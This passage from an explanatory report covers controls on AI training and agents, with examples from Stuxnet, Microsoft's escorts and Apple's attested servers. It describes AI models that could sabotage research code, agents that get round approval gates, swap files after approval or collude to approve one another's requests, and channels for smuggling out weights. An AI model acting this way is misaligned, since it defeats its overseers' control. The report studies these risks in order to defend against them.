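These figures assume that each administrator is compromised independently of the others. If all 20 approve changes through a shared account, one stolen password is enough for both approvals and the risk returns to 18.2%. The same can happen if each administrator can modify the tool that counts the approvals, because any one of them could make it accept a change that nobody else has seen. Even if they can't modify the tool, a 1% chance of it being compromised would raise the total risk from 1.7% to 2.7%.

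The risks from different people with access are rarely independent. One convincing fake login page may fool several administrators in the same week. In the ByteDance case, the former colleagues write that they opened the investigation to everyone on the team because they trusted one another. A second approver adds very little protection if they trust the first enough to approve without looking.

### What AI developers have published

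Google's advice to limit a training job to the data it needs applies the principle of least privilege to programs. Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it announced stronger security for its most capable models, including authorisation by two people for access to model weights (the numbers a model has learned) and stricter procedures for approving changes to its systems. The rule for weights is aimed mainly at theft, and a developer could follow it and still let one engineer change the training data.

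The engineer with access to a training run may now be an AI model. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that Claude models used in its own research could, in the worst case, deliberately insert bugs into code or design flawed experiments, making the next generation of models less safe. Its evidence that current models are unlikely to do this includes audits of their behaviour before release. Such audits can miss things, which is a good reason to also limit what the models can change.

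### The same rules applied to AI agents

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how well such limits work. In Jing's system, a planner proposes an action, a gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the records. The gate, its rules and the records are stored where the agent cannot write. Jing tested eight configurations on 313 cases, including ordinary tasks, openly dangerous commands, and dangerous commands disguised to get past the rules.

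When the agent had direct access to the computer, 98.3% of the disguised commands that could run succeeded. A simple text-matching gate reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of separate roles reduced it to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, which restricts where a program can write regardless of whether the gate approved the command, reduced it to 7.7% (9 of 117).

Jing instructed three leading models to seek approval before any dangerous action, but 94.7% of attempts to get around the instruction succeeded. This is a fair test of agents running unattended, but it overstates the risk when someone is supervising, because Jing counted a request for approval as if the agent had approved the action itself.

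One flaw in an early version closely resembles the problem with data-loading code. The gate approved a description of the action without checking the file that would run, so an agent could obtain approval and then swap the file. In two of seven trials, the swapped file deleted a decoy. Jing then tied each approval to a hash of the exact file and had the executor check the file again just before running it. With that second check, the share of blocked attacks on the approval process rose from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another flaw let an agent reuse an old approval, until Jing made each approval valid only once. Tests uncovered both flaws after design reviews had missed them.

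The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran some of the commands against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, a similar rate, but the model had predicted none of those five. One deleted a file outside the agent's permitted area because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the disk that held the agent's workspace. The study covers one Windows computer and a benchmark that its author designed, so the percentages may not apply to a company's training cluster.

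Jing did not test colluding agents. According to an industry analysis cited in the study, agents can approve their own requests by passing them through one another, which a person can't do. In the earlier arithmetic, two copies of the same model are like two administrators who share a password, because an argument that persuades one is likely to persuade the other.

### The cost to research

Researchers who train models change their code many times a day, and most of those changes fail or lead nowhere. Requiring a second signature for each change would slow the work, and colleagues who face dozens of requests may start approving them unread. Controls on agents can also block legitimate work. In Jing's results, the most secure configuration refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), though with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. All six refusals came from the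 sandbox rather than the gate, mostly because the two had different lists of permitted folders, so better configuration could probably prevent some of them.

Weak controls can also slow research. Tian's former colleagues say that the video project's training at times could not run steadily for two or three hours, and that for a month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. These colleagues have an interest in describing the damage as severe, and nobody has published a comparison with the delay that stricter controls would have caused. Still, the measures most relevant to their account, such as locking the shared libraries and letting people stop only their own jobs, would rarely have hindered honest researchers. Two-person approval makes most sense for the few things that many runs depend on, such as released datasets, shared software and the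 program that computes the scores.

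## Data diodes at nuclear plants: hardware that passes data one way

Most of the controls that would have helped at ByteDance are software, and whoever administers the software can change them. A data diode's hardware fixes the direction in which data can travel, so there are no rules to change. Governments developed the first ones in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly to bring information into classified networks without letting secrets out. Nuclear plants use them to send data out instead, so that staff elsewhere can see the plant's readings but can't send it commands.

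### A light source at one end, a detector at the other

An ordinary fibre-optic connection uses two glass fibres, one for each direction, with a light source and a detector at each end. The simplest data diode keeps only one of the fibres. A laser or LED at the sending end turns data into flashes of light, and a detector at the receiving end turns the flashes back into electrical signals. Because the receiving end has no light source and the sending end has no detector, an attacker who took over the computers on both sides still couldn't send anything back through the link without physically installing more hardware.

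A firewall is a computer that reads each packet (a small block of data with an address) and uses a list of rules to decide whether to pass it on. Even if the rules allow only connections that start on the inside, the firewall has to let the replies in, and an attacker who controls the outside computer can hide an attack in a reply. Administrators also make mistakes in the rules, and the firewall's own software can have flaws. NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* (2016) cites serious flaws that Juniper, Fortinet and Cisco disclosed in their security products within a few months of each other. NCC Group sells data diodes, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the manufacturers themselves disclosed the flaws.

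Some products sold as data diodes enforce one-way flow in software, so they share much of the firewall's weakness. A hardware diode is simple enough for evaluators to examine thoroughly, and NCC Group's own diode is certified at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products.

### What US regulators ask of nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses U.S. nuclear plants, which keep their critical digital systems isolated from the internet. The country had 55 operating plants with 94 reactors in January 2026, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026).

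Diodes are not strictly compulsory at these plants, though they are often described that way. The binding rule dates from 2009, and its current text is in the eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. It requires "high assurance" of protection against cyberattacks and "defense-in-depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces others. The rule doesn't mention diodes. The one-way links come from guidance, and a plant may use another method if it can justify the choice.

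The 2022 draft of *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalised in 2023, describes an acceptable design with five levels. Safety and security systems belong in Level 4, the most protected. Data may flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The NRC prefers to enforce one-way flow with hardware rather than software, with the transmitter on the more secure side and the receiver on the less secure side.

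A data diode that lets readings leave a plant but blocks incoming commands enforces Biba's strict integrity policy in hardware. It does not keep the readings confidential. Reversing the link would enforce the Bell-LaPadula secrecy rules instead, so the same device can protect either integrity or secrecy, depending on which end has the light source.

Only one of the 55 plants based its security plan on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide. The other 54 used a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, which the NRC had also accepted. Both documents list 147 security controls. NRC inspectors have found hundreds of deficiencies since 2022, so an approved plan doesn't prove that a plant follows it. Inspections are also moving from every two years to every three, starting in 2026. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed further changes to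 the security rules, partly to reduce the burden on plants.

### What the plant gains and loses

The main benefit is that people outside the plant can monitor it without being able to affect it. Waterfall Security's *Securing the Digital Nuclear Generation Perimeter*, a vendor's account of an unnamed US nuclear operator, describes a replica of the plant's operating database on the operator's business network. The plant sends its readings through the one-way link, and software on the other side uses them to update the replica. Engineers can query the replica as often as they like without any query reaching the plant.

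A diode can also be cheaper than complete isolation. SERDP-ESTCP, a US defence research programme, gives the example of energy-saving contracts in which someone has to travel to a site to collect hard drives. Each trip can cost thousands of dollars, and the data can be six months old. A diode could supply the same data continuously for less than the price of one trip.

But nobody on the business network can request a reading that the plant isn't already sending. A supplier can't log in remotely to diagnose a fault, and an engineer who wants to change a setting has to be on the protected side. SERDP-ESTCP also warns that some projects need extra equipment to convert their data, or produce more data than the devices can carry.

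### Protocols that expect an answer

Most network software relies on replies. Under TCP, the protocol behind much of the internet's traffic, two computers exchange setup messages before any data moves, and the receiver then acknowledges what arrives. The sender resends anything the receiver doesn't acknowledge, and slows down if the receiver can't keep up. None of this works across a diode. Some network cards also shut down a fibre port when they detect no incoming light, so the builder has to disable that check.

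The usual solution is to put a proxy, a stand-in computer, on each side of the diode. A computer in the plant opens a normal two-way TCP connection to the first proxy, which answers as the real destination would. This proxy extracts the data and sends it through the diode in numbered packets that need no answer. The second proxy puts the packets back in order and opens a new TCP connection to the destination. Coleman, a vice president at the diode maker Owl Cyber Defense, says the company's product works this way.

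The plant's computer receives an acknowledgement, but this means only that the first proxy has the data. If the second proxy is switched off, the plant's computer still reports a successful transfer.

A real acknowledgement has to travel against the diode's direction, so it needs a separate return channel. In *Air-Gapped Network*, a master's thesis on exchanging files with isolated networks, Dave adds a return channel that confirms whole files instead of packets. The US Naval Research Laboratory built the Network Pump, which lets only acknowledgements return. Even acknowledgements can leak a little information, because someone who controlled both sides could send a message by varying the delay before each one.

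Owl Cyber Defense (2019) claims that its diodes eliminate a one-way link's exposure to network attack. In the same white paper, the company advertises a box with two pairs of diodes facing in opposite directions, which restores a two-way connection. Each diode still passes data only one way, but an attacker can get replies again. The protection then depends on how well the box restricts the connection.

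### The chance that a file arrives whole

Without acknowledgements, the sender has to include enough extra data in advance to make up for losses. Suppose a plant sends a 1 GB file in packets that each carry 1,400 bytes:

1,000,000,000 / 1,400 ≈ 714,000 packets.

If the link loses one packet in a million at random, the chance that all of them arrive is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^714,000 ≈ e^(−0.714) ≈ 0.49.

So a link that sounds very reliable damages about half of all files this size. Sending every packet twice helps enormously if the losses are independent. A packet is then missing only if both copies fail, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹². The chance that this happens to any packet in the file is about

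714,000 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷,

or less than one in a million. The price is twice the traffic.

Losses on a real link are often not independent. The receiver can't ask the sender to slow down, so if the receiving computer is busy for a moment, its memory fills up and it drops everything that arrives until it catches up. At one gigabit per second, a pause of 10 milliseconds destroys about 900 packets in a row. If the sender transmits each copy straight after the original, most of these packets disappear together with their copies. Even if only one lost packet in ten takes its copy with it, the chance of failure is about

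714,000 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ≈ 7%,

which is roughly 100,000 times higher than the calculation with independent losses suggested.

One remedy is to send the whole file and then send it again, so that a short pause can't hit both copies of a packet. Error-correcting codes do the same job with less traffic. In the simplest kind, the sender adds up the packets in a group, bit by bit, and sends the sum as an extra packet. If one packet goes missing, the receiver can work it out from the sum and the other packets. More complex codes can add, say, five repair packets to every 100, and the receiver can rebuild the group from any 100 of the 105.

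If each group's packets were sent together, a burst of 900 losses would still destroy an entire group. So the sender interleaves the groups, sending the first packet of every group, then the second of every group, and so on. The file has about 7,140 groups, so a burst of 900 losses removes at most one packet from each. The code could repair a gap of up to 5 × 7,140 = 35,700 packets, or about 0.4 seconds.

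| Method | Extra traffic | Chance of failure if losses are independent | Survives a single 10 ms pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each packet once | none | 51% | no |
| Each packet twice in a row | 100% | 0.00007% | no |
| Whole file, then whole file again | 100% | 0.00007% | yes |
| 5 repair packets per 100, interleaved | 5% | negligible | yes |

An error-correcting code can't recover the data if the receiver is off for an hour. The receiver can detect the loss afterwards from missing packet numbers or a hash that doesn't match, but someone then has to telephone the plant and ask for the file again, and the sender must have kept a copy. If the sender also transmits regular "still running" messages, their absence shows the receiving side that the link or the sender has stopped.

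### Which way to point a diode in an AI system

For behaviour logs, the diode lets data pass only from the AI system to the log store. NCC Group recommends a similar arrangement for recordings of phone calls and transactions that financial regulators may want to inspect, with a diode between the source and the recording system.

In a nuclear plant, the protected system is on the sending side of the diode, so it never has to process anything from outside. A log store is on the receiving side and has to accept entries from a system that nobody fully trusts, so a maliciously formed entry could exploit a flaw in its software. The diode still makes such an attack much harder, because an agent can't log in to the store through it and gets no reply to show whether the attack has worked. NCC Group accepts the same limit for security cameras, where an intruder who takes over a camera may be able to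 send data to the monitoring centre, but the centre can't send anything back.

An outward link can also leak data. For example, a model's weights could leave through it disguised as log entries. The security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, explains that monitoring the volume of data crossing a diode can reveal sudden changes that indicate malicious activity. Such monitoring would probably catch a terabyte of weights on a link that normally carries a few gigabytes a day, but not a short message.

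A diode pointed inwards can deliver training data to an isolated cluster while preventing anyone inside from using that link to send data out. It does not stop poisoned data, which travels in the permitted direction, and the error correction will ensure it arrives intact. The content therefore needs a separate check. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, a 2026 paper on transfers between networks, assigns this check to a dedicated hardware component, alongside another that controls access. Such a component can reject a badly formed file, but probably not poisoned text that looks ordinary.

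A training cluster also has to release the finished model, so it needs an outward link as well as an inward one. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's summary of British government advice, recommends separate import and export paths, each one-way in hardware. A developer can then check incoming data on one path and whatever leaves on the other.

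Most of the evidence that diodes are in daily use comes from companies that sell them, and their examples are from fields older than AI. In 2016, NCC Group saw most private-sector adoption in industrial control systems, and Waterfall's customer is a nuclear operator. Neither example shows whether AI developers use diodes. Several published proposals would use one-way links in AI clusters for a different purpose, to let outsiders check what the cluster does.

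### One-way taps for inspecting AI clusters

If countries agreed to limits on AI development, inspectors would need to know what a data centre was computing, but its operator would not want them to see its models or its customers' data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the two sides could jointly monitor network traffic in and out, which would make it harder to move model weights improperly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sketches a system of network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a line. The taps would log random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips, and would be built to show signs of tampering. Tapping individual chips would be very difficult, but taps on servers or racks would reveal less.

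Baker and colleagues also suggest filling a cluster's memory with data and checking that the cluster can return it, which would leave little room for a hidden model. A receive-only tap can't run this check because it can't send data to the cluster.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, developed a more detailed design. Every line between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway. Ordinary traffic still flows both ways, but the gateway computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator stores the data itself. Later, the inspectors can pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation without showing them the data. They don't need to check everything. If the operator has misreported one record in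 a thousand, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record with a probability of

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%.

Neither side has to trust the other's computers, because the design relies on optics. A passive splitter sends part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre without using electronics. A splitter on the inspectors' line gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. Light can also travel backwards through a splitter, so an optical isolator, which passes light in only one direction, stops the operator from sending light back up the second fibre to interfere with the inspectors' signal.

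The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic. Packets contain fields whose values are partly arbitrary, and the gateway overwrites these with random numbers. If one side chose the numbers alone, it could encode a message in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

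The largest remaining leak is in the model's own output. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic mean that a repeated computation may not match exactly, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token within that tolerance. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, with the whole cluster busy and the operator in control of every output. Making the computations exactly repeatable would remove most of the leak, and some developers have already managed this under fixed conditions. But nobody had built the gateway in hardware when Cankaya and colleagues published the design, and it assumes that the data centre has no other way to communicate, which inspectors would have to establish by physical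 monitoring.

### Updates need another way in

A diode that only sends data out of a plant also blocks the software updates the plant's computers need. Staff historically carried these in on USB sticks or other removable media, a practice Dave criticises as slow, error-prone and open to abuse by insiders. NCC Group gives Stuxnet as an example of malware that can enter this way. The next section begins with Stuxnet's attack on the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz.

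The Nuclear Regulatory Commission states that a diode alone is not adequate protection, because attackers can get around it through suppliers, portable devices, wireless connections or physical access to the plant. For updates to equipment behind a diode, the agency accepts a combination of measures that ensure the update contains no known malware and was not altered in transit. However, a scan for known malware can miss new malware, and an integrity check in transit can't reveal earlier tampering at the supplier.

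## Maintenance access to isolated systems: Natanz, Microsoft's cloud and Apple's servers

An attacker who can use an isolated system's maintenance channel doesn't have to break through the barrier around it. Natanz, Microsoft's cloud and Apple's servers handled maintenance very differently.

| | Natanz enrichment plant | Microsoft's US defence cloud | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
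| How changes get in | engineers' laptops and USB sticks | commands that a cleared "escort" enters for a foreign engineer | signed software releases |
| Who could stop a bad change | the engineer who opens the file | the escort | each user's device, which checks a public list |
| Main weakness | a malicious file can look like a normal one | many escorts can't judge the commands | users still have to trust the hardware and Apple |

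### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Natanz is an Iranian plant that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. Its control systems had no connection to the internet. But the controllers that operate the plant's valves and motors have no screens or keyboards, so engineers program them from a separate computer, often a laptop that they carry to the controller and plug in.

Stuxnet, malware that a Belarusian antivirus company found in 2010, used this route. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the code and published footage of the plant, and describes two versions. The earlier one, which somebody uploaded to a virus-checking site in 2007, could not spread by itself. The attackers had to install it on an engineer's computer or pass on a USB stick with an infected configuration file, which looked much like an ordinary project for the plant's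 Siemens controllers and took effect when the engineer opened it.

The later version of Stuxnet, from 2009, could copy itself across trusted networks and USB sticks. Langner suggests that the attackers had lost direct access to the computers of authorised staff, or that a different company maintained the equipment they now wanted to reach. In the leading account, contractors unknowingly carried it into the plant. The security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran, and its competitor Kaspersky later identified most of them as industrial automation companies. Dutch journalists have since reported that a Dutch engineer helped bring Stuxnet into the plant, but no government has confirmed this.

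### Normal readings from a plant under attack

The earlier version attacked the system that protects the centrifuges from high gas pressure. Its code sat between the controller's normal program and the sensors and valves, and usually passed signals through unchanged. When it attacked, it first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The control room's screens and automatic alarms relied on the same readings, so both indicated normal operation. The normal program kept running, but its commands no longer affected the valves.

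The attackers also had to deceive the separate devices that controlled the valves for releasing excess pressure. Langner suspects that Stuxnet changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these devices registered any signal, however high, as normal pressure.

The later version sped the centrifuges up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner found that, unlike the earlier version, it didn't replay recorded readings, although many accounts say it did. It suspended the controller's normal program, which also updated the speeds held in memory, so monitoring software that read the memory would have found the last values from before the attack. These unchanging values would have looked right because centrifuges normally run at a constant speed.

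Langner doesn't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the centrifuge trouble at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. Iran's centrifuges had an unreliable design and often broke even without sabotage, which would have made extra breakages less suspicious.

An isolated behaviour log can still record false readings. If the plant had sent every reading through a data diode to write-once storage, the archive would have passed every integrity check and shown a plant running normally, because Stuxnet falsified the readings before they could be logged. Tian's former colleagues allege something similar about ByteDance's training log.

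Sometimes the false entries themselves contain a clue. Real sensor readings fluctuate slightly. If a sensor reports once a second, and noise makes each reading equally likely to be any of ten values, the chance that a 21-second stretch exactly repeats the one before it is

(1/10)²¹ = 10⁻²¹.

A ten-minute replay would contain about 28 identical copies of the recording, so a simple program could detect the repetition in a log that kept the raw values. This wouldn't work for the frozen speeds, which matched normal operation, or against an attacker who added random noise to the recording.

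A measurement the attacker doesn't control is more dependable. Langner points out that workers in the centrifuge hall could have heard the machines slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a power meter or a network monitor on separate hardware. If the log shows the chips idle for an hour when the meter shows them drawing full power, the log is probably wrong. But a power meter doesn't record which commands an agent ran, so it can expose a large omission but not a single altered entry.

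### How often removable media was the route

The security company ESET examined 17 sets of malicious tools that attackers had built over 15 years to reach air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. All 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows, SecurityWeek reports. According to Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems*, more than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on files that Windows runs automatically from a drive. An ESET researcher said USB drives were the only way into such networks that anyone had observed.

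ESET's survey doesn't show that all attacks on isolated systems arrive by USB. It counted only tools that set up a hidden, offline line of communication between the isolated network and the attacker, and carrying a USB drive back and forth is an obvious way to do that. It would leave out an insider who typed in commands or a supplier who shipped a tampered machine, and it couldn't include attacks that nobody had discovered. Even if the 17 were a random sample of all attacks, up to about 16% of attacks could use another route, because at that rate a sample of 17 would still contain only USB attacks about 5% of the time (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 5%).

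TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later ESET investigation of GoldenJackal, a group that used USB drives to steal information from isolated government systems in Europe.

ESET, which sells security software, recommends running up-to-date security software on isolated machines because it can block several common kinds of attack. The advice is reasonable, but every update has to enter the isolated network. The package service that supplied OpenAI's isolated agents with software in 2026 was also a maintenance channel, and a section below covers it.

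### Microsoft's digital escorts

Whoever carried Stuxnet into Natanz may not have known they were doing so. Microsoft's arrangement for the US Defense Department, by contrast, had a person watch maintenance work for problems. The department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but many of the engineers who maintain Microsoft's cloud work in other countries. From about 2016, Microsoft therefore used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands on the foreign engineers' behalf. The US newsroom ProPublica revealed the practice in July 2025.

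An engineer, who might be in China, would take on a repair request, and an escort in the United States would join them on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as installing an update or changing a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. The systems held data just below the "classified" level, including material that directly supports military operations.

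A contractor that supplied escorts advertised the job in January 2025, with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and specific technical skills were "nice to have". One of its escorts told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." The escort's team had about 50 people and handled hundreds of requests a month from engineers in China alone. The contractor replied that it checks applicants' technical skills and trains them.

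Microsoft said the arrangement was consistent with government requirements. It told ProPublica that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts were trained to protect data and prevent harm, and that an internal process called Lockbox checked whether requests were safe. An employee in the United States takes part in that review, but Microsoft wouldn't explain how the process works. A former Microsoft vice president who had helped develop the idea said audit logs could reveal problems and considered the remaining risk minimal.

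The foreign engineers did lack direct access, but that offers little reassurance, because a command has the same effect whoever pastes it in. Microsoft also maintained that it had told the government about the programme, but the security plan it submitted in 2025, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention China or foreign engineers.

Nobody has shown publicly that an escorted engineer attacked a government system. The Defense Department opened an investigation in August 2025 into whether Microsoft's engineers in China had compromised national security. In 2026 the department told ProPublica it couldn't comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

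### Why an escort's approval adds so little

Two-person approval, discussed in the ByteDance section, assumes that the second person can tell a good change from a bad one. Suppose one command in 10,000 is malicious. An escort who can't recognise malicious commands might approve 99% of them, and 99% of harmless ones as well. Of the commands that get through, one in 10,000 is still malicious, so the approval has told nobody anything. A skilled reviewer who approves 99% of harmless commands but only 20% of malicious ones does much better:

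(0.0001 × 0.20) / (0.0001 × 0.20 + 0.9999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00002,

or about one in 50,000. A capable attacker would disguise the command and bring the reviewer's success rate down again, which is easier the less the reviewer knows.

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea. Jing's early approval gate had the same flaw, because it never checked the file. Erickson still defended the escorts, saying they were mainly there to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and that they provided a recording and a witness.

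A recording can help investigators and may deter some attackers, but it doesn't stop a command from taking effect. The escort who spoke to ProPublica expected an attack to be caught eventually, though perhaps not before it did damage. Guidelines from the US standards agency NIST had already recommended that escorts for on-site maintenance be "technically qualified". Microsoft's escorts met the citizenship rule, which is easy to check, but often lacked the recommended technical skill.

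The reason was largely cost. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with defense officials for Microsoft, said they had raised the possibility of the company hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He said this would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive, and called escorts "the path of least resistance". An escort who understood the work well enough to judge it could probably do much of it and would expect to be paid accordingly, so most of the saving came from hiring escorts without that level of skill.

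People who supervise AI agents can end up in the escort's position. An agent may propose hundreds of commands an hour in a language its supervisor reads poorly, and the supervisor can only approve them or hold up the work. Training supervisors more would help up to a point, but it's more reliable to restrict the agent to operations whose effects somebody has worked out in advance, or to test each command on a copy of the system first.

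### What changed after July 2025

ProPublica reported that Microsoft announced within days that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. Microsoft had used a similar arrangement for other departments, including Justice and Treasury, and suggested it would stop using China-based engineers there too. In August the Defense Department sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit of the escort programme. ProPublica noted that the department still considered escorted engineers from some other countries a potentially acceptable risk.

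The department's new rules of September 2025 address the skills gap more directly. ProPublica reports that escorts must now be technically qualified in the specific code or system involved. Companies must also log the commands, the changed settings, and the identities of both the escort and the engineer. If a log named only the escort, who types the commands, investigators would have identified the wrong person even if every command was recorded accurately.

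In December Congress went further on nationality with a law that bars people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from any direct or indirect access to the department's cloud. The ban applies even when a US citizen supervises them, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). The department also had to brief Congress on the changes by June 2026 and then once a year for three years, according to ProPublica. The ban makes it harder for those four governments to put pressure on a maintenance engineer. It does nothing about an engineer from elsewhere with a grudge or a stolen password, so the rule on qualified escorts is probably more useful.

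### Apple's servers without an administrator login

Apple tried to make such supervision unnecessary by removing most of what administrators can do on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which run AI models too large for a phone. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's June 2024 introduction to the system, explains that administrators of cloud services usually log in with wide powers during an outage, and that it is very hard to limit what they do then.

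Apple's servers therefore have no remote shell (the text interface administrators normally use to type commands) and no tools for inspecting a running program. They also have no general-purpose logging. Only predefined kinds of log entries and measurements can leave the server, after several layers of review. A server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add more while it is running. If the predefined measurements don't explain a fault, staff can't log in to investigate. Software fixes have to arrive as new signed releases, so updates become the main maintenance channel.

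In *PCC* (2024), the independent security firm Trail of Bits judged that Apple's design was exceptional and that more effort had gone into it than into most other cloud AI services. Few companies could easily copy it, because Apple designs its own chips, servers and operating system.

Apple built this system for privacy, and its servers delete each request after answering it. A behaviour log has to be kept, but the same method could protect it. If the logging program were part of the signed software and nobody could log in to switch it off, an administrator would have no ordinary way to hide an hour of an agent's activity. The developer would have to decide in advance what to record, and couldn't add detail during an incident without a new release.

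### Remote attestation, step by step

A promise to run only certain software means little if users can't check it. Remote attestation lets one computer check over a network what software another is running, with a security chip in the second computer providing the evidence. In Apple's system, it works roughly as follows:

1. Apple inspects each server during manufacture and again at the data centre. It then issues a certificate for keys that belong to that server's Secure Enclave, a security processor built into the main chip.
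2. When the server starts, its hardware checks that Apple has signed each piece of software, and records measurements (hashes) of the code.
3. The server produces an attestation, a signed statement that contains these measurements and is tied to a public key. The matching private key cannot leave the Secure Enclave.
4. Apple separately publishes the measurements of every release in a public log that can only grow, a type of log that the next section explains.
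5. A user's phone checks the server's certificate and attestation, and looks for the measurements in the public log.
6. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

The check in steps 5 and 6 is automatic, unlike the optional hash check for LAION's datasets, and an iPhone won't send a request to a server that fails it. If an administrator secretly installed altered software on a server, the server's measurements would change and iPhones would stop sending it requests.

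With attestation, a developer could also refuse to send training data to any machine whose code, libraries or settings didn't match the reviewed versions. This check would have exposed the changes that Tian's former colleagues describe.

### What the phone's check can't establish

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation identifies the software but can't rule out flaws or backdoors in it. If the approved program has a bug that leaks data, the attestation will still be valid. An attacker who exploits a bug in running software may also change what it does without changing the measurements taken at start-up.

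Apple relies on outside researchers to find such problems. It publishes the finished software for every release, with source code for some components, including the program that filters outgoing logs. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run a release on their own Macs and earn up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code or $1 million for the most serious remote attacks. But Apple can take up to 90 days after listing a release to publish its software. Until then, a phone can confirm that the release is on the list, but it is possible that nobody outside Apple has examined it.

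Users also have to trust Apple as the signer of updates. If someone inside the company signed a malicious release and added it to the public log, phones would accept it. The log would preserve the evidence, which is a deterrent, but the harm could occur before anyone noticed. Apple also writes the phone software that performs the check, so a phone update could weaken the check without any change to the servers.

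The hardware is even harder for users to examine. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it and activating a switch that detects tampering. Several teams compare records when the server arrives, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. These measures should make it expensive to tamper with many servers. Apple accepts that a sophisticated attacker might still compromise one, so it tries to limit the damage. An outside company's relay hides where each request came from, and only a small group of servers can read each request, so the attacker can't choose whose requests to capture.

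In June 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, which use hardware Apple doesn't make. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must also rest on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, much as some actions require approval from two people. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, list the main parts as NVIDIA's AI chips, Google's Titan security chip and Intel processors with TDX, a protection that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine.

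### Physical attacks on protected processors

People with physical access can defeat protections of this type. Processors with TDX, or AMD's equivalent, encrypt data before sending it to the memory modules. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same location to the same result, and the team used these repetitions to recover secret keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

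The stolen keys included some that the processors used to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid attestation for a machine that runs different software, so step 5 above would succeed when it should fail. NVIDIA's protection for AI chips depends partly on the processor beside them, and the team showed that they could undermine this protection too.

A month earlier, researchers led by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had published Battering RAM, an attack that used a $50 device on an older type of memory. The device behaved normally while the server checked itself at start-up and only later began redirecting data. Intel and AMD responded to these attacks by saying that their protections do not cover this kind of physical tampering.

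None of these experiments attacked Apple's own chips, and Apple says it doesn't rely on memory encryption alone in Google's data centres. But the attacks show that an attestation is weaker evidence if the person relying on it can't trust the people who handle the server. Data-centre technicians routinely replace memory modules, and they could install an extra component without a password. The risk is greatest when the server's owner is the suspect, because the owner decides who may open the machine. A regulator would face this problem when seeking proof of what a company's AI system has been running.

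### The small computer inside most servers

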